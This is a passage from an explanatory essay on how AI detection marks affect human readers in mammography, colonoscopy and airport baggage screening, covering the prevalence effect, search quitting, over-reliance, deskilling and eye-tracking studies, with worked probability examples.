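Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew's experiment doesn't show whether people miss targets in this situation, because displays without a ring never contained a T. It shows only that people with a reliable aid stopped searching these displays sooner. They did so even though they hadn't worked out that the displays never contained a T. On average, they thought 18% of them did, compared with 27% in the group with an unreliable aid.

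## Does the AI's silence make a lesion seem less likely?

People miss more of the things they don't expect to find, and an image without marks is less likely to contain a lesion than an average image. This could explain why readers miss cancers on mammograms that have no marks to distract them. Part of the drop in detection may therefore be a sensible response to the absence of marks.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

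*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the best-known demonstration of the prevalence effect. In the laboratory, volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, see-through pictures of other objects. As tools became rarer, misses rose from 7% to 30%, and volunteers decided much faster that a display had no tool.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening list over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read about eight of these each, and none reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The added cases raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer.

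The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers (15) in the clinic and 12% of the same set in the session. All six readers there found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Besides the number of cancers, the session differed from the clinic in that the readers knew they were in a study and may have had fewer interruptions. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should, if anything, try harder for patients they believe to be real. In *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, published in Scientific American, the team suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

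### Quitting sooner and demanding more evidence

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) reports that when targets become rare, people demand more evidence before they call an item a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. A radiologist may therefore look at a faint shadow and dismiss it, or stop searching before looking at it.

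In their experiment, the decision criterion and the time people took to answer "no target" both changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time people took to find a target did not. A stricter criterion alone would not easily explain why people answered "no target" faster when targets were rare. Kunar and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment that supports the idea of early quitting, in which most misses of rare targets happened because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target.

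The change in strictness is the better established of the two. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets was lower by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

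In the hospital study, a stricter criterion doesn't seem to explain all of the extra misses. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same calculation as for the British mammography studies, a stricter criterion alone would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. Less thorough searching could explain some of the rest. The split between these causes is very uncertain because the set included only 50 healthy women.

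Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raised a different objection in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, arguing that people who see almost no targets get used to pressing the "no" key and often press it by mistake. Kunar and colleagues let volunteers correct such slips as they searched mammograms for one particular cancer. Corrections cut misses from 18.5% to 10.2% when 2% of the images contained the cancer, and from 1.8% to 0.7% when half did. Slips therefore explain a good part of the effect, but people still missed the cancer far more often when it was rare.

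### How much less likely is a lesion without a mark?

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 50 of them have cancer. The software marks 90% of the cancers and leaves 90% of the healthy women unmarked. It therefore misses 5 cancers and leaves 8,955 of the 9,950 healthy women unmarked. Of the 8,960 mammograms without marks, 5 contain a cancer, which is about 0.56 in every 1,000, compared with 5 in every 1,000 before the software ran.

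The general formula is

P(lesion | no mark) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)s]

where p is the prevalence, a is the software's sensitivity and s is its specificity. The top line is the share of all women who have a cancer without a mark. The bottom line adds the healthy women without a mark. It is often easier to think in odds, because a missing mark multiplies the odds of cancer by (1 − a)/s. Here that is 0.1/0.9, so the odds fall to a ninth.

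| Cancers the software marks | Healthy women it leaves unmarked | Cancers per 1,000 women without a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.0 |

All four rows use a rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 women. In the first row, a radiologist who spends 30 seconds on each mammogram would come across an unmarked cancer about once in 15 hours of reading unmarked mammograms. Without the software, she would come across a cancer about every 100 minutes.

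When a cue before each display shows how likely a target is, people adjust both their criterion and the point at which they quit searching, as they do when targets become rarer overall. The absence of an AI mark is also a cue to how likely a lesion is, and it may have the same effect whether or not the reader thinks about probabilities.

Marks could also lead a reader to search unmarked images for less time without changing what she expects to find. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted targets into displays so that people found them sooner or later than usual. When people found targets quickly, they spent over 3 seconds (25%) less time on displays that had none. Marks that help a radiologist find some cancers faster could therefore lead her to stop searching sooner on every mammogram.

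### How much less should a reader search?

Searching unmarked images less can be a good use of limited time. Suppose our radiologist has a fixed number of hours. She finds 80% of cancers when she spends the same time on every mammogram, and each extra second gives her the same chance of finding a cancer she has not yet found. She finds the most cancers if she divides her time so that one more second would be equally useful on any mammogram.

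With the software that is right 90% of the time, she should then spend about 28% less time on unmarked mammograms and use the saved time on marked ones. She would find 69% of the unmarked cancers instead of 80%, but nearly all of the marked ones, for a total of about 480 out of 500 cancers instead of 400. The real benefit would be smaller, because a reader soon runs out of things to check around a mark. But even a ninefold drop in the odds of cancer justifies only a modest cut in time, because the first few seconds on any image are the most productive.

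A reader can also reasonably become stricter, and this has a larger effect. Suppose she recalls a woman whenever the chance of cancer, given everything she knows, is above a fixed level. If a missing mark cuts the odds of cancer to a ninth, she needs nine times as much evidence from the mammogram itself. For the radiologist who finds 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women on her own, that raises the criterion from 0.22 to about 1.26. A mark makes her less strict.

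| | Cancers she recalls | Healthy women she clears |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 80% | 90% |
| No mark | 42% | 99% |
| Mark | 97% | 60% |
| All women, with the software | 92% | 95% |

She now misses more than half of the unmarked cancers, although she sees as well as before and makes fewer mistakes overall. A large loss on unmarked cancers therefore doesn't prove that readers rely on the software too much. Her loss is 38 percentage points, more than the 32 points in Taib and colleagues' study.

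The calculation assumes that unmarked cancers look as suspicious to the reader as marked ones. Unmarked cancers are often the faint ones, so the overall benefit would be smaller. All of the harm falls on women whose cancers are unmarked, and the calculation can't settle whether that is acceptable.

### When does it become over-reliance?

A reader relies too much on the software when she cuts back her search, or raises the evidence she needs to call something a lesion, by more than the software's accuracy justifies. She may do this because she overrates the software. If she believes that it marks 98% of cancers when it marks 80%, she will think that about 0.11 in every 1,000 unmarked mammograms contain a cancer. The true figure is 1.1, ten times higher.

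Everyday work makes this mistake easy to make. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 4,500 without marks from the 90% software, and only two or three would contain a cancer. If she misses one, she may not find out until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening, which can be up to three years later, according to Kunar and colleagues. Meanwhile, nearly every unmarked mammogram she clears seems to confirm that the software was right.

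Timely feedback might not help. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Radiologists rarely get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the prevalence effect.

A reader can also be right about the software's average accuracy but overlook the kinds of lesion it tends to miss. Some signs of cancer are much rarer than cancer itself. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, give the example of architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern, and which appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

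Suppose 5 of the 50 cancers in our 10,000 women show up only as a distortion, and the software marks 2 of these 5 and 43 of the other 45. It still marks 90% of all cancers. Among women without a mark, the chance of one of the other cancers falls from 4.5 to 0.22 per 1,000, about a twentieth of what it was. The chance of a cancer that shows up only as a distortion falls much less, from 0.5 to 0.33 per 1,000. These cancers make up a tenth of the total and three fifths of those left unmarked. On an unmarked mammogram, a well-informed reader would spend less time looking for other cancers, but nearly as much looking for distortions.

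People seem to do the opposite with rare kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the software also misses rare kinds of cancer more often, the reader will be worst at finding the cancers that the software is most likely to leave unmarked.

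### Red boxes and rare masses

Kunar and colleagues directly tested the combination of rare targets and marks. After the experiment in which volunteers looked for one particular cancer without an aid, another 24 volunteers did the same task with red boxes as marks. They knew that a cancer could appear outside a box or on an image without one. Each volunteer saw 5,000 images, of which 100 (2%) had a cancer. Sixty of the cancers were inside a box, 20 were on images with a box elsewhere, and 20 were on images with no box. Of the 4,900 healthy images, 1,170 also had a box.

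These numbers give the chance that a volunteer would find a cancer in each situation.

| Where the cancer was | Chance of a cancer there | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a box | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Any image, no aid (first experiment) | 2% | 10.2% |
| Outside a box, once the volunteer has ruled out the box | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| Image with no box | 0.5% | 25.8% |

The less likely a cancer was, the more often volunteers missed it. They also cleared healthy images without a box in 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.93 seconds in the experiment without an aid. They wrongly reported cancers no less often, so the extra misses seem to come more from ending the search early than from being stricter about what to report. This fits the task, in which a cancer was easy to recognise when looked at directly. Overall, volunteers with the aid missed about 11.5% of the cancers, so the aid did not help them.

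When half of the images had a cancer, 21% of the images without a box had one, so it was worth looking at them carefully. Volunteers missed only 1.7% of the cancers on those images.

Different people did the task with and without the aid, and those with it looked at five times as many images, so tiredness might explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Tiredness can't easily explain the differences between boxed and unboxed images, because the same people saw both.

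The results were less clear when volunteers had to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. With the aid, they missed 16% of the rare cancers on images without a box and 24% of those on images where the box was in the wrong place. A separate group without the aid had missed 20%. Images without a box were the least likely to have a mass, so if expectation were all that mattered, volunteers should have missed the most cancers there. The misplaced box itself also seems to have caused some misses.

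The 16% also doesn't show that a missing box was harmless. Volunteers with the aid reported a mass on 32% of the healthy images without a box, compared with 13% of healthy images in the group with no aid. The aided volunteers found slightly more cancers but were much worse at telling images with a mass from images without one (d′ of about 1.4, compared with 2.0 in the unaided group).

The boxes also affected how well volunteers judged whether a mass they had found was cancerous or benign. They were right about 72% of the cancers inside a box and 74% of those on images without one, but only 60% of those outside a box. They were also less accurate on benign masses outside the box (70%) than inside it (78%). Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that any mass outside the box was probably benign, but that assumption alone should have made them better at identifying benign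 masses there. The misplaced box may have made them less sure of what they saw.

### Test sets in which half the cases have cancer

Researchers usually put many cancers in their test sets, because a realistic set would need thousands of healthy cases. If half of the cases are cancerous and the software is right 90% of the time, 10% of the unmarked cases have cancer. In screening, the figure is under 0.06%. Readers of a test set have much more reason to keep searching when they see no mark, so experiments such as the box experiment with one known cancer may understate the loss.

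The test set could also overstate the effect of a missing mark in screening, where radiologists already expect to find nothing and a missing mark may add little to that expectation. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. In the test set, a missing mark lowers the chance of cancer from 50% to 10%, so at that rate readers would become stricter by about two standard deviations. In screening, a missing mark lowers the chance by less than half a point, and the shift would be almost nothing.

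If readers respond to odds instead, the two shifts should be the same size, because a missing mark divides the odds by nine in both settings. If they respond as the players did to very rare items, the loss should be larger in screening. Caruso and colleagues found few studies with a prevalence below 1%, so it's unclear which of these is right for a screening clinic. The volunteers in Drew, Guthrie and Reback's experiment lost more when targets were rare, which makes an understatement more likely.

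Evans and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gur and others in which prevalence made no difference to the area under the curve, but a reanalysis by Gur's group found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. A test set can therefore show no change in overall accuracy even though readers would miss a different number of cancers in the clinic.

Using AI to remove healthy women from the radiologist's list would raise prevalence, but not by much. In Wolfe's example, which Hall quotes, removing half of the women only doubles the share with cancer. Evans and colleagues considered even a threefold rise, from 0.3% to 1%, too small to change how radiologists behave. To get from 0.4% to 10%, the software would have to remove 96% of the women without removing any with cancer. If the radiologist read only the marked mammograms in our example, about 4% of those mammograms would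 contain cancer, but nobody would look at the 5 mammograms with unmarked cancers.

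## What happens to an endoscopist's gaze when AI watches for polyps?

Endoscopists who watch colonoscopy videos with AI move their eyes slightly less than they do without it, but they find about as many polyps. Studies without AI suggest that where endoscopists look affects what they find. Researchers have barely measured how endoscopists respond to polyps that the software never marks. The better-known dispute, over whether AI erodes endoscopists' skills, concerns how they perform when the software is off.

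### A picture that moves

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly pulls it back while she searches the lining, or mucosa, on a screen. She removes the polyps she finds because some of them, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The detection software, or CADe, analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

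A radiologist can return to any part of a mammogram, but a polyp may cross the endoscopist's screen in a few seconds. At about three fixations per second, if a polyp is in view for three seconds, she can make about nine fixations across the whole picture in that time. The AI's boxes also come and go, so a polyp may be unmarked for its first few seconds on the screen and marked after that.

The endoscopist also steers the camera. If she doesn't look behind a fold, a polyp there never appears on the screen and the software can't mark it. The absence of boxes is therefore evidence only about the mucosa she has exposed, and she will be too reassured if she treats it as evidence about the whole colon. Current devices don't warn her when she leaves mucosa unexposed or withdraws the camera too quickly, as Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out in a letter published next to *Endoscopist deskilling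 risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

The software may therefore help careful endoscopists more than careless ones. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, endoscopists who usually found many adenomas found at least one in 45.8% of patients when using AI and 39.2% without it. For those who usually found few, the figures were 20% and 19.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each group had only two endoscopists, so this is weak evidence.

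### Less eye movement, the same number of polyps

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, 10 of them novices. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained no polyp, but GI Genius, a commercial detection program, had put at least one false box on each. Everyone watched all the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the program's boxes and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 17 people.

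| Median result | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time from a polyp's appearance to the button press | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Healthy mucosa reported as a polyp | 4 times | 6 times |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, videos without a polyp | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to mark a polyp, much faster than the viewers, but its boxes did not make the viewers significantly faster. Troya and colleagues suggest that people lost time checking every box.

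Results from other experiments fit this explanation. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* (Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study in which ten endoscopists watched 50 clips. They first looked at a polyp after 0.69 seconds with AI and 0.85 seconds without it. In another study, nine trainees watched clips in which researchers had drawn boxes around the polyps to imitate perfect software. The trainees looked at 93% of the polyps with the boxes and 81% without them. Boxes apparently bring the eyes to a polyp sooner, but the viewer still has to decide what she is looking at. Troya and colleagues timed that decision as well as the button press.

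Eye travel fell by about 6.5% over all the videos and by 10.6% in those without a polyp. Troya and colleagues think viewers kept their gaze still while waiting for a box to appear, which would put them at risk of missing a polyp that the AI never marks.

The experiment doesn't establish that people search less when the software marks nothing, because false boxes could also have held the viewers' eyes in place. Viewers looked at the false boxes for about 44% of the time the boxes were on screen. Testing whether people search less would require videos of healthy colon without any boxes, which the experiment didn't include.

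Shorter eye travel isn't necessarily a bad sign. In another experiment that Sivananthan and colleagues review, four endoscopists looked for the source of bleeding under ordinary light and under a special red light that makes blood vessels easier to see. Their eyes moved less under the red light, presumably because they had less searching to do. Total distance also doesn't show which parts of the screen a viewer neglected, because her eyes can travel a long way just going back and forth between two spots.

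The experiment could hardly have shown viewers missing more polyps, because most of the polyps were easy to see. The median viewer found 16 of the 17 without help. The viewers also watched recorded videos rather than steering the endoscope themselves. In a real colonoscopy, an endoscopist who looks less at the edges of the screen may also steer towards them less often, and so expose less mucosa.

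### Polyps without a box

Troya and colleagues report no polyp that the software failed to mark, though they don't state that it marked all 17. The software's five slowest boxes appeared 3.3 to 6.0 seconds after the polyp did. Four of these polyps were also among the five that people without AI took longest to find, with median times of 5.8 to 19.2 seconds. Most viewers would therefore have seen a box before noticing the polyp themselves. The experiment shows little about how people treat a polyp with no box.

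Detection software leaves some polyps unmarked. In *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023) tested software on 39 subtle polyps that expert endoscopists had nearly overlooked during real procedures. The software marked 31 and missed 8. Seven trainees found 30% of the same polyps on average, and four medical students found 15%.

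The trainees and students never saw the software's boxes, so the study can't show whether boxes elsewhere would have made them worse at finding the eight polyps it missed. But even if a trainee missed all eight and accepted only half of the software's 31 correct boxes, she would find about 40% of the polyps instead of 30%. An expert who already finds most polyps has less to gain from the boxes and more to lose from relying on them.

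Ahmad and colleagues also tracked the same participants' eyes as they searched still images with 25 subtle polyps. Participants had 12 seconds to look at each image and then 10 seconds to mark anything suspicious. They never looked at 34% of the polyps they missed, and looked at the other 66% without reporting them. The researchers counted any pause of at least 50 milliseconds as a look, whereas Kundel used 480 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors. Participants may therefore have only glanced at many of the polyps they looked at but didn't report.

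For beginners, then, a narrower search would mainly add to the smaller group of misses. An endoscopist could also notice something faint but decide it can't be a polyp because the software hasn't marked it. That would add to the larger group, and measurements of eye travel wouldn't detect it.

### Does it matter where an endoscopist looks?

The best evidence that guiding endoscopists' gaze toward the edges of the screen improves adenoma detection comes from EYE-SIGHT, a randomised trial of 400 patients in Japan. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes how Satoshi Ono and colleagues mounted an eye tracker on the screen and divided the picture into a grid of 25 squares. In half of the colonoscopies, the endoscopist heard a high tone when looking at one of the 16 outer squares and a low tone when looking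 elsewhere. In the others, the tone never changed.

With the feedback, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% without it. This share, called the adenoma detection rate, is the usual measure of an endoscopist's quality. They also found more adenomas per patient with the feedback (1.34 against 0.95) in about the same search time (8.4 minutes against 8).

The outer squares make up 64% of the screen, but without feedback endoscopists spent only 25.8% of their gaze there. With feedback, they spent 33.7%. Feedback mainly helped those who usually spent less than 26% of their gaze on the edges. Endoscopists already above that level didn't improve, as one would expect if looking at the edges caused the gain.

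The tones may have helped in other ways, however. A sound that responds to every glance could keep an endoscopist alert, and one who looks at the edge of the picture may also steer the scope towards it. The endoscopists knew when they were getting feedback and may have tried harder. The extra adenomas they found were mostly flat or 5 to 9 mm wide. They didn't find more adenomas of 10 mm or larger, or more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat polyps that can also become cancerous.

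Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) looked for the most useful part of the screen's edge in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*. They analysed gaze data from 158 colonoscopies by five experts in an earlier trial of gaze feedback, excluding time spent examining and removing polyps. When the experts found an adenoma, they had spent 13.7% of their gaze on the bottom row of the screen, compared with 9.6% when they found none. The share of gaze on all the edges combined did not differ significantly (17.9% against 16.2%).

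The link between gaze at the bottom row of the screen and detection is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to look there. The experts also searched longer in the patients with adenomas (524 seconds against 461), and more of those patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for search time and sex. But finding one polyp may change how an endoscopist searches for the next, in which case the gaze pattern would be partly a result of detection.

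The experts' eyes also moved about 10% less, on average, in the colonoscopies where they found an adenoma. If this holds generally, the shorter eye travel that Troya and colleagues measured could be an improvement. But Sivananthan and colleagues cite a small early study in which three experts' eyes moved faster than three trainees' eyes, so the relationship between eye speed and skill is unclear.

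Older studies also disagree about whether looking at the edges of the screen is linked to finding more polyps. In one study of 18 endoscopists, those who looked more often and for longer at the outer parts of the screen had higher polyp detection rates (correlations of about 0.55). In a 2010 study of 11 endoscopists, those who looked more at the centre found more adenomas (a correlation of 0.67). Sivananthan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the 2010 study's small sample and early methods. The EYE-SIGHT result is more convincing than any of these correlations because Ono and colleagues changed where people looked and then counted what they found.

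Neither Ono's nor Ishibashi's group tested AI, but their results suggest that an endoscopist would find fewer unboxed polyps if boxes pulled her eyes away from the edges. Boxes that appeared at the edges often enough could have the opposite effect. Troya and colleagues published gaze maps for only one expert and one novice watching one video, which is too little to tell which effect occurs.

### Recording gaze during real colonoscopies

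In *Measuring gaze patterns during colonoscopy*, Dik, Hooge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten endoscopists as each performed two real colonoscopies without AI. Comparing gaze with and without AI needs many more recordings, because every patient's colon is different and an endoscopist can't search the same one twice under identical conditions.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy*, collected data that could help answer this question. They tracked the eyes of students, nurses, and novice and senior endoscopists who watched recorded withdrawals with and without AI, and added 80 video segments from live procedures. They argue that recorded clips can't capture the demands of live colonoscopy, in which the endoscopist has to move the camera and look for lesions at the same time.

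The Dutch study REVEAL compared endoscopists' gaze during live colonoscopies with and without AI, mainly by measuring the average time they looked at each area. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* lists the study as completed, with 52 patients at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen. A copy of the registry entry by Syfrah (2022), last updated in August 2025, gives an end date of November 2024 but no results. The study was observational, so the patients or endoscopists in the two groups may differ in ways that affect gaze. It is also too small to show whether a difference in gaze leads to missed polyps.

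### What trials of the software can detect

Trials that randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without AI measure the overall effect, including any harm from a narrower search. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 such trials with more than 36,000 patients. Endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. They found advanced growths, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer, in 12.7% with AI and 11.5% without it.

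Not every trial found a gain. AI did not significantly improve adenoma detection in a trial of 914 patients in German private practices, ReachMD reports. It also did not improve detection in a trial at expert centres of patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colon cancer, according to AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. At Zhou's hospital, detection was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the hospital stopped using it.

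These trials measure whether endoscopists do better or worse overall with AI, but they can't measure how many unmarked polyps were missed, because a polyp that neither the endoscopist nor the software found goes unrecorded. The adenoma detection rate also leaves out some misses. A patient counts as a success once the endoscopist finds one adenoma, even if they overlook a second one that the software didn't mark.

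Repeating a colonoscopy straight away reveals some of the polyps missed the first time. *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* used this method with trainees. AI didn't change their adenoma detection rate but reduced the share of adenomas they missed. That is reassuring about AI's average effect on trainees. To find out what happens to unmarked polyps, researchers would also have to check the recording of the first examination for which missed polyps had appeared on screen and whether AI had drawn a box around them.

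Cancers that appear after a colonoscopy would be the most important sign of missed lesions. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation for or against AI because the evidence on cancer and deaths was very uncertain. A later US conference report, described by HMP Global Learning Network, found cancer 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in 0.21% of patients before AI was in use and 0.11% during the period when it was. The researchers matched patients on their characteristics, but other aspects of care may have improved over the same years.

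In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system, nearly 78% liked using the software, but half thought it produced too many false alerts and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

### When the software is off

Endoscopists who regularly use AI could also lose skill and do worse without it. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, which is deferring to a wrong AI suggestion during a procedure. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. With the software off, endoscopists can't be distracted by boxes or reassured by their absence, so any decline in performance must come from a change in the endoscopists themselves.

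Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

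Patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. Zhou adds that the researchers didn't report how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which could change the detection rate considerably. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and general trends over time as other possible explanations.

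About 62% of the earlier patients were women, compared with 55% of the later ones. Men had 1.8 times the odds of having an adenoma found, so the larger share of men alone should have raised the detection rate. The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for several such differences between the groups.

The deskilling explanation fits less well with the later colonoscopies that used AI. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. If the patients were comparable, the endoscopists did no better with AI than they once had without it, although trials usually find that AI raises detection. Either their skills had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection in the later period both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough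 to be due to chance, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, points out that if the endoscopists in a randomised trial already use AI regularly, they may perform worse without it than they otherwise would have, which would make the software look better. In the extreme case, a 6-point loss in the group without AI would account for most of the 8-point gain in the meta-analysis. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether each trial's endoscopists had used AI before.

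Budzyń and colleagues cite Troya and colleagues' gaze results as a possible explanation for the loss. But Troya and colleagues compared videos with and without boxes, and did not test whether months of using the software change how people look at a screen without it. Budzyń's group did not track anyone's eyes. Replying to letters about their study, they call it hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

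A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for longer and found no such loss. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 endoscopists who performed 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients over three years, with or without AI. They found more adenomas with AI. Without it, those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

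The Polish endoscopists' average detection rate before AI, 28.4%, would have put them in the better Japanese group. The studies also differ in length, with three months of exposure to AI in Poland and three years in Japan. Endoscopists in both studies continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, so a lack of unaided practice doesn't obviously explain why detection fell only in Poland. Neither study had a group of endoscopists who never used AI, so we can't tell how detection would have changed without it.

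In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) raise the concern that AI boxes may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In the Japanese data, invasive cancers made up 1.8% of the group without AI and 0.7% of the group with it, and endoscopists also found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger without AI. This would resemble the harm people fear from marks in mammography.

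In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the numbers were small: 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) without AI and 72 with it. The group thinks differences between the patients are a more likely explanation, since software mainly helps with small lesions and the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across.

The percentages also seem to exaggerate the difference in cancers. The 31 cancers found without AI are 1.8% of about 1,700, and the 16 found with it are 0.7% of about 2,300. But matching normally produces groups of equal size, here 2,356 patients each, so the percentages seem to be shares of the lesions found, not of the patients. AI helps endoscopists find many more tiny adenomas, which lowers the share of lesions that are dangerous even if they find as many dangerous ones. Counted per patient, high-grade adenomas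 were nearly as common with AI (3.1%) as without it (3.4%). Cancers were still less common with AI (0.7% against 1.3%), and that difference is unlikely to be chance. But for distraction to explain it, endoscopists would have to overlook cancers two centimetres wide, which is harder to believe than a difference between the two groups of patients.

Beginners might respond differently, because they can't lose skills they haven't yet learned. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that the software could become a crutch for trainees and hide their weaknesses until they have to work without it. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently than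 those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

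## What does baggage screening show about threats the machine does not flag?

Airport screeners who work with explosives detection software still find most of the complete bombs it leaves unmarked. They miss most of the unmarked bombs hidden inside electronic devices, although it is unclear how many of those they would find without the software. The software can also affect their search for things it is not designed to detect. Screeners missed more knives when it sometimes marked a harmless object in a bag that also contained a knife.

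### A few seconds per bag

A screener checks an X-ray image of each cabin bag for guns, knives and bombs, then either lets the bag through or sends it to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosives. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires, and screeners learn to recognise these parts in training. An explosive charge on its own is much harder to spot because it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

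The software draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that current systems that use several X-ray views mark 75% to 90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. In most countries, every bag with a frame goes straight to the second search. In other countries, the screener decides whether the frame is right, much as a radiologist decides about a mark on a mammogram.

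Real threats are extremely rare, so airports insert X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%, several times the share of screened women who have cancer.

Baggage screening is a useful comparison because trained staff search cluttered images for rare targets, and researchers can decide which targets the software leaves unmarked. But people pack bags however they like, while organs are in roughly the same place in every patient. Screeners also look for several kinds of threat, and the software may cover only one. Airports can insert images of threats to measure how many a screener misses, while a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for years. A false alarm at the checkpoint causes a delay of a few minutes and a missed bomb could destroy an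 aircraft, so a screener has more reason to report a doubtful object than a radiologist has to recall a woman for more tests.

### Complete bombs

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images. They compared three versions of the software. The first resembled the systems in use at airports, the second had a stricter threshold, and the third imitated a system that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre behind the study, gives these figures:

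| Explosives marked | Harmless bags marked | Marks that were right | Marks that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

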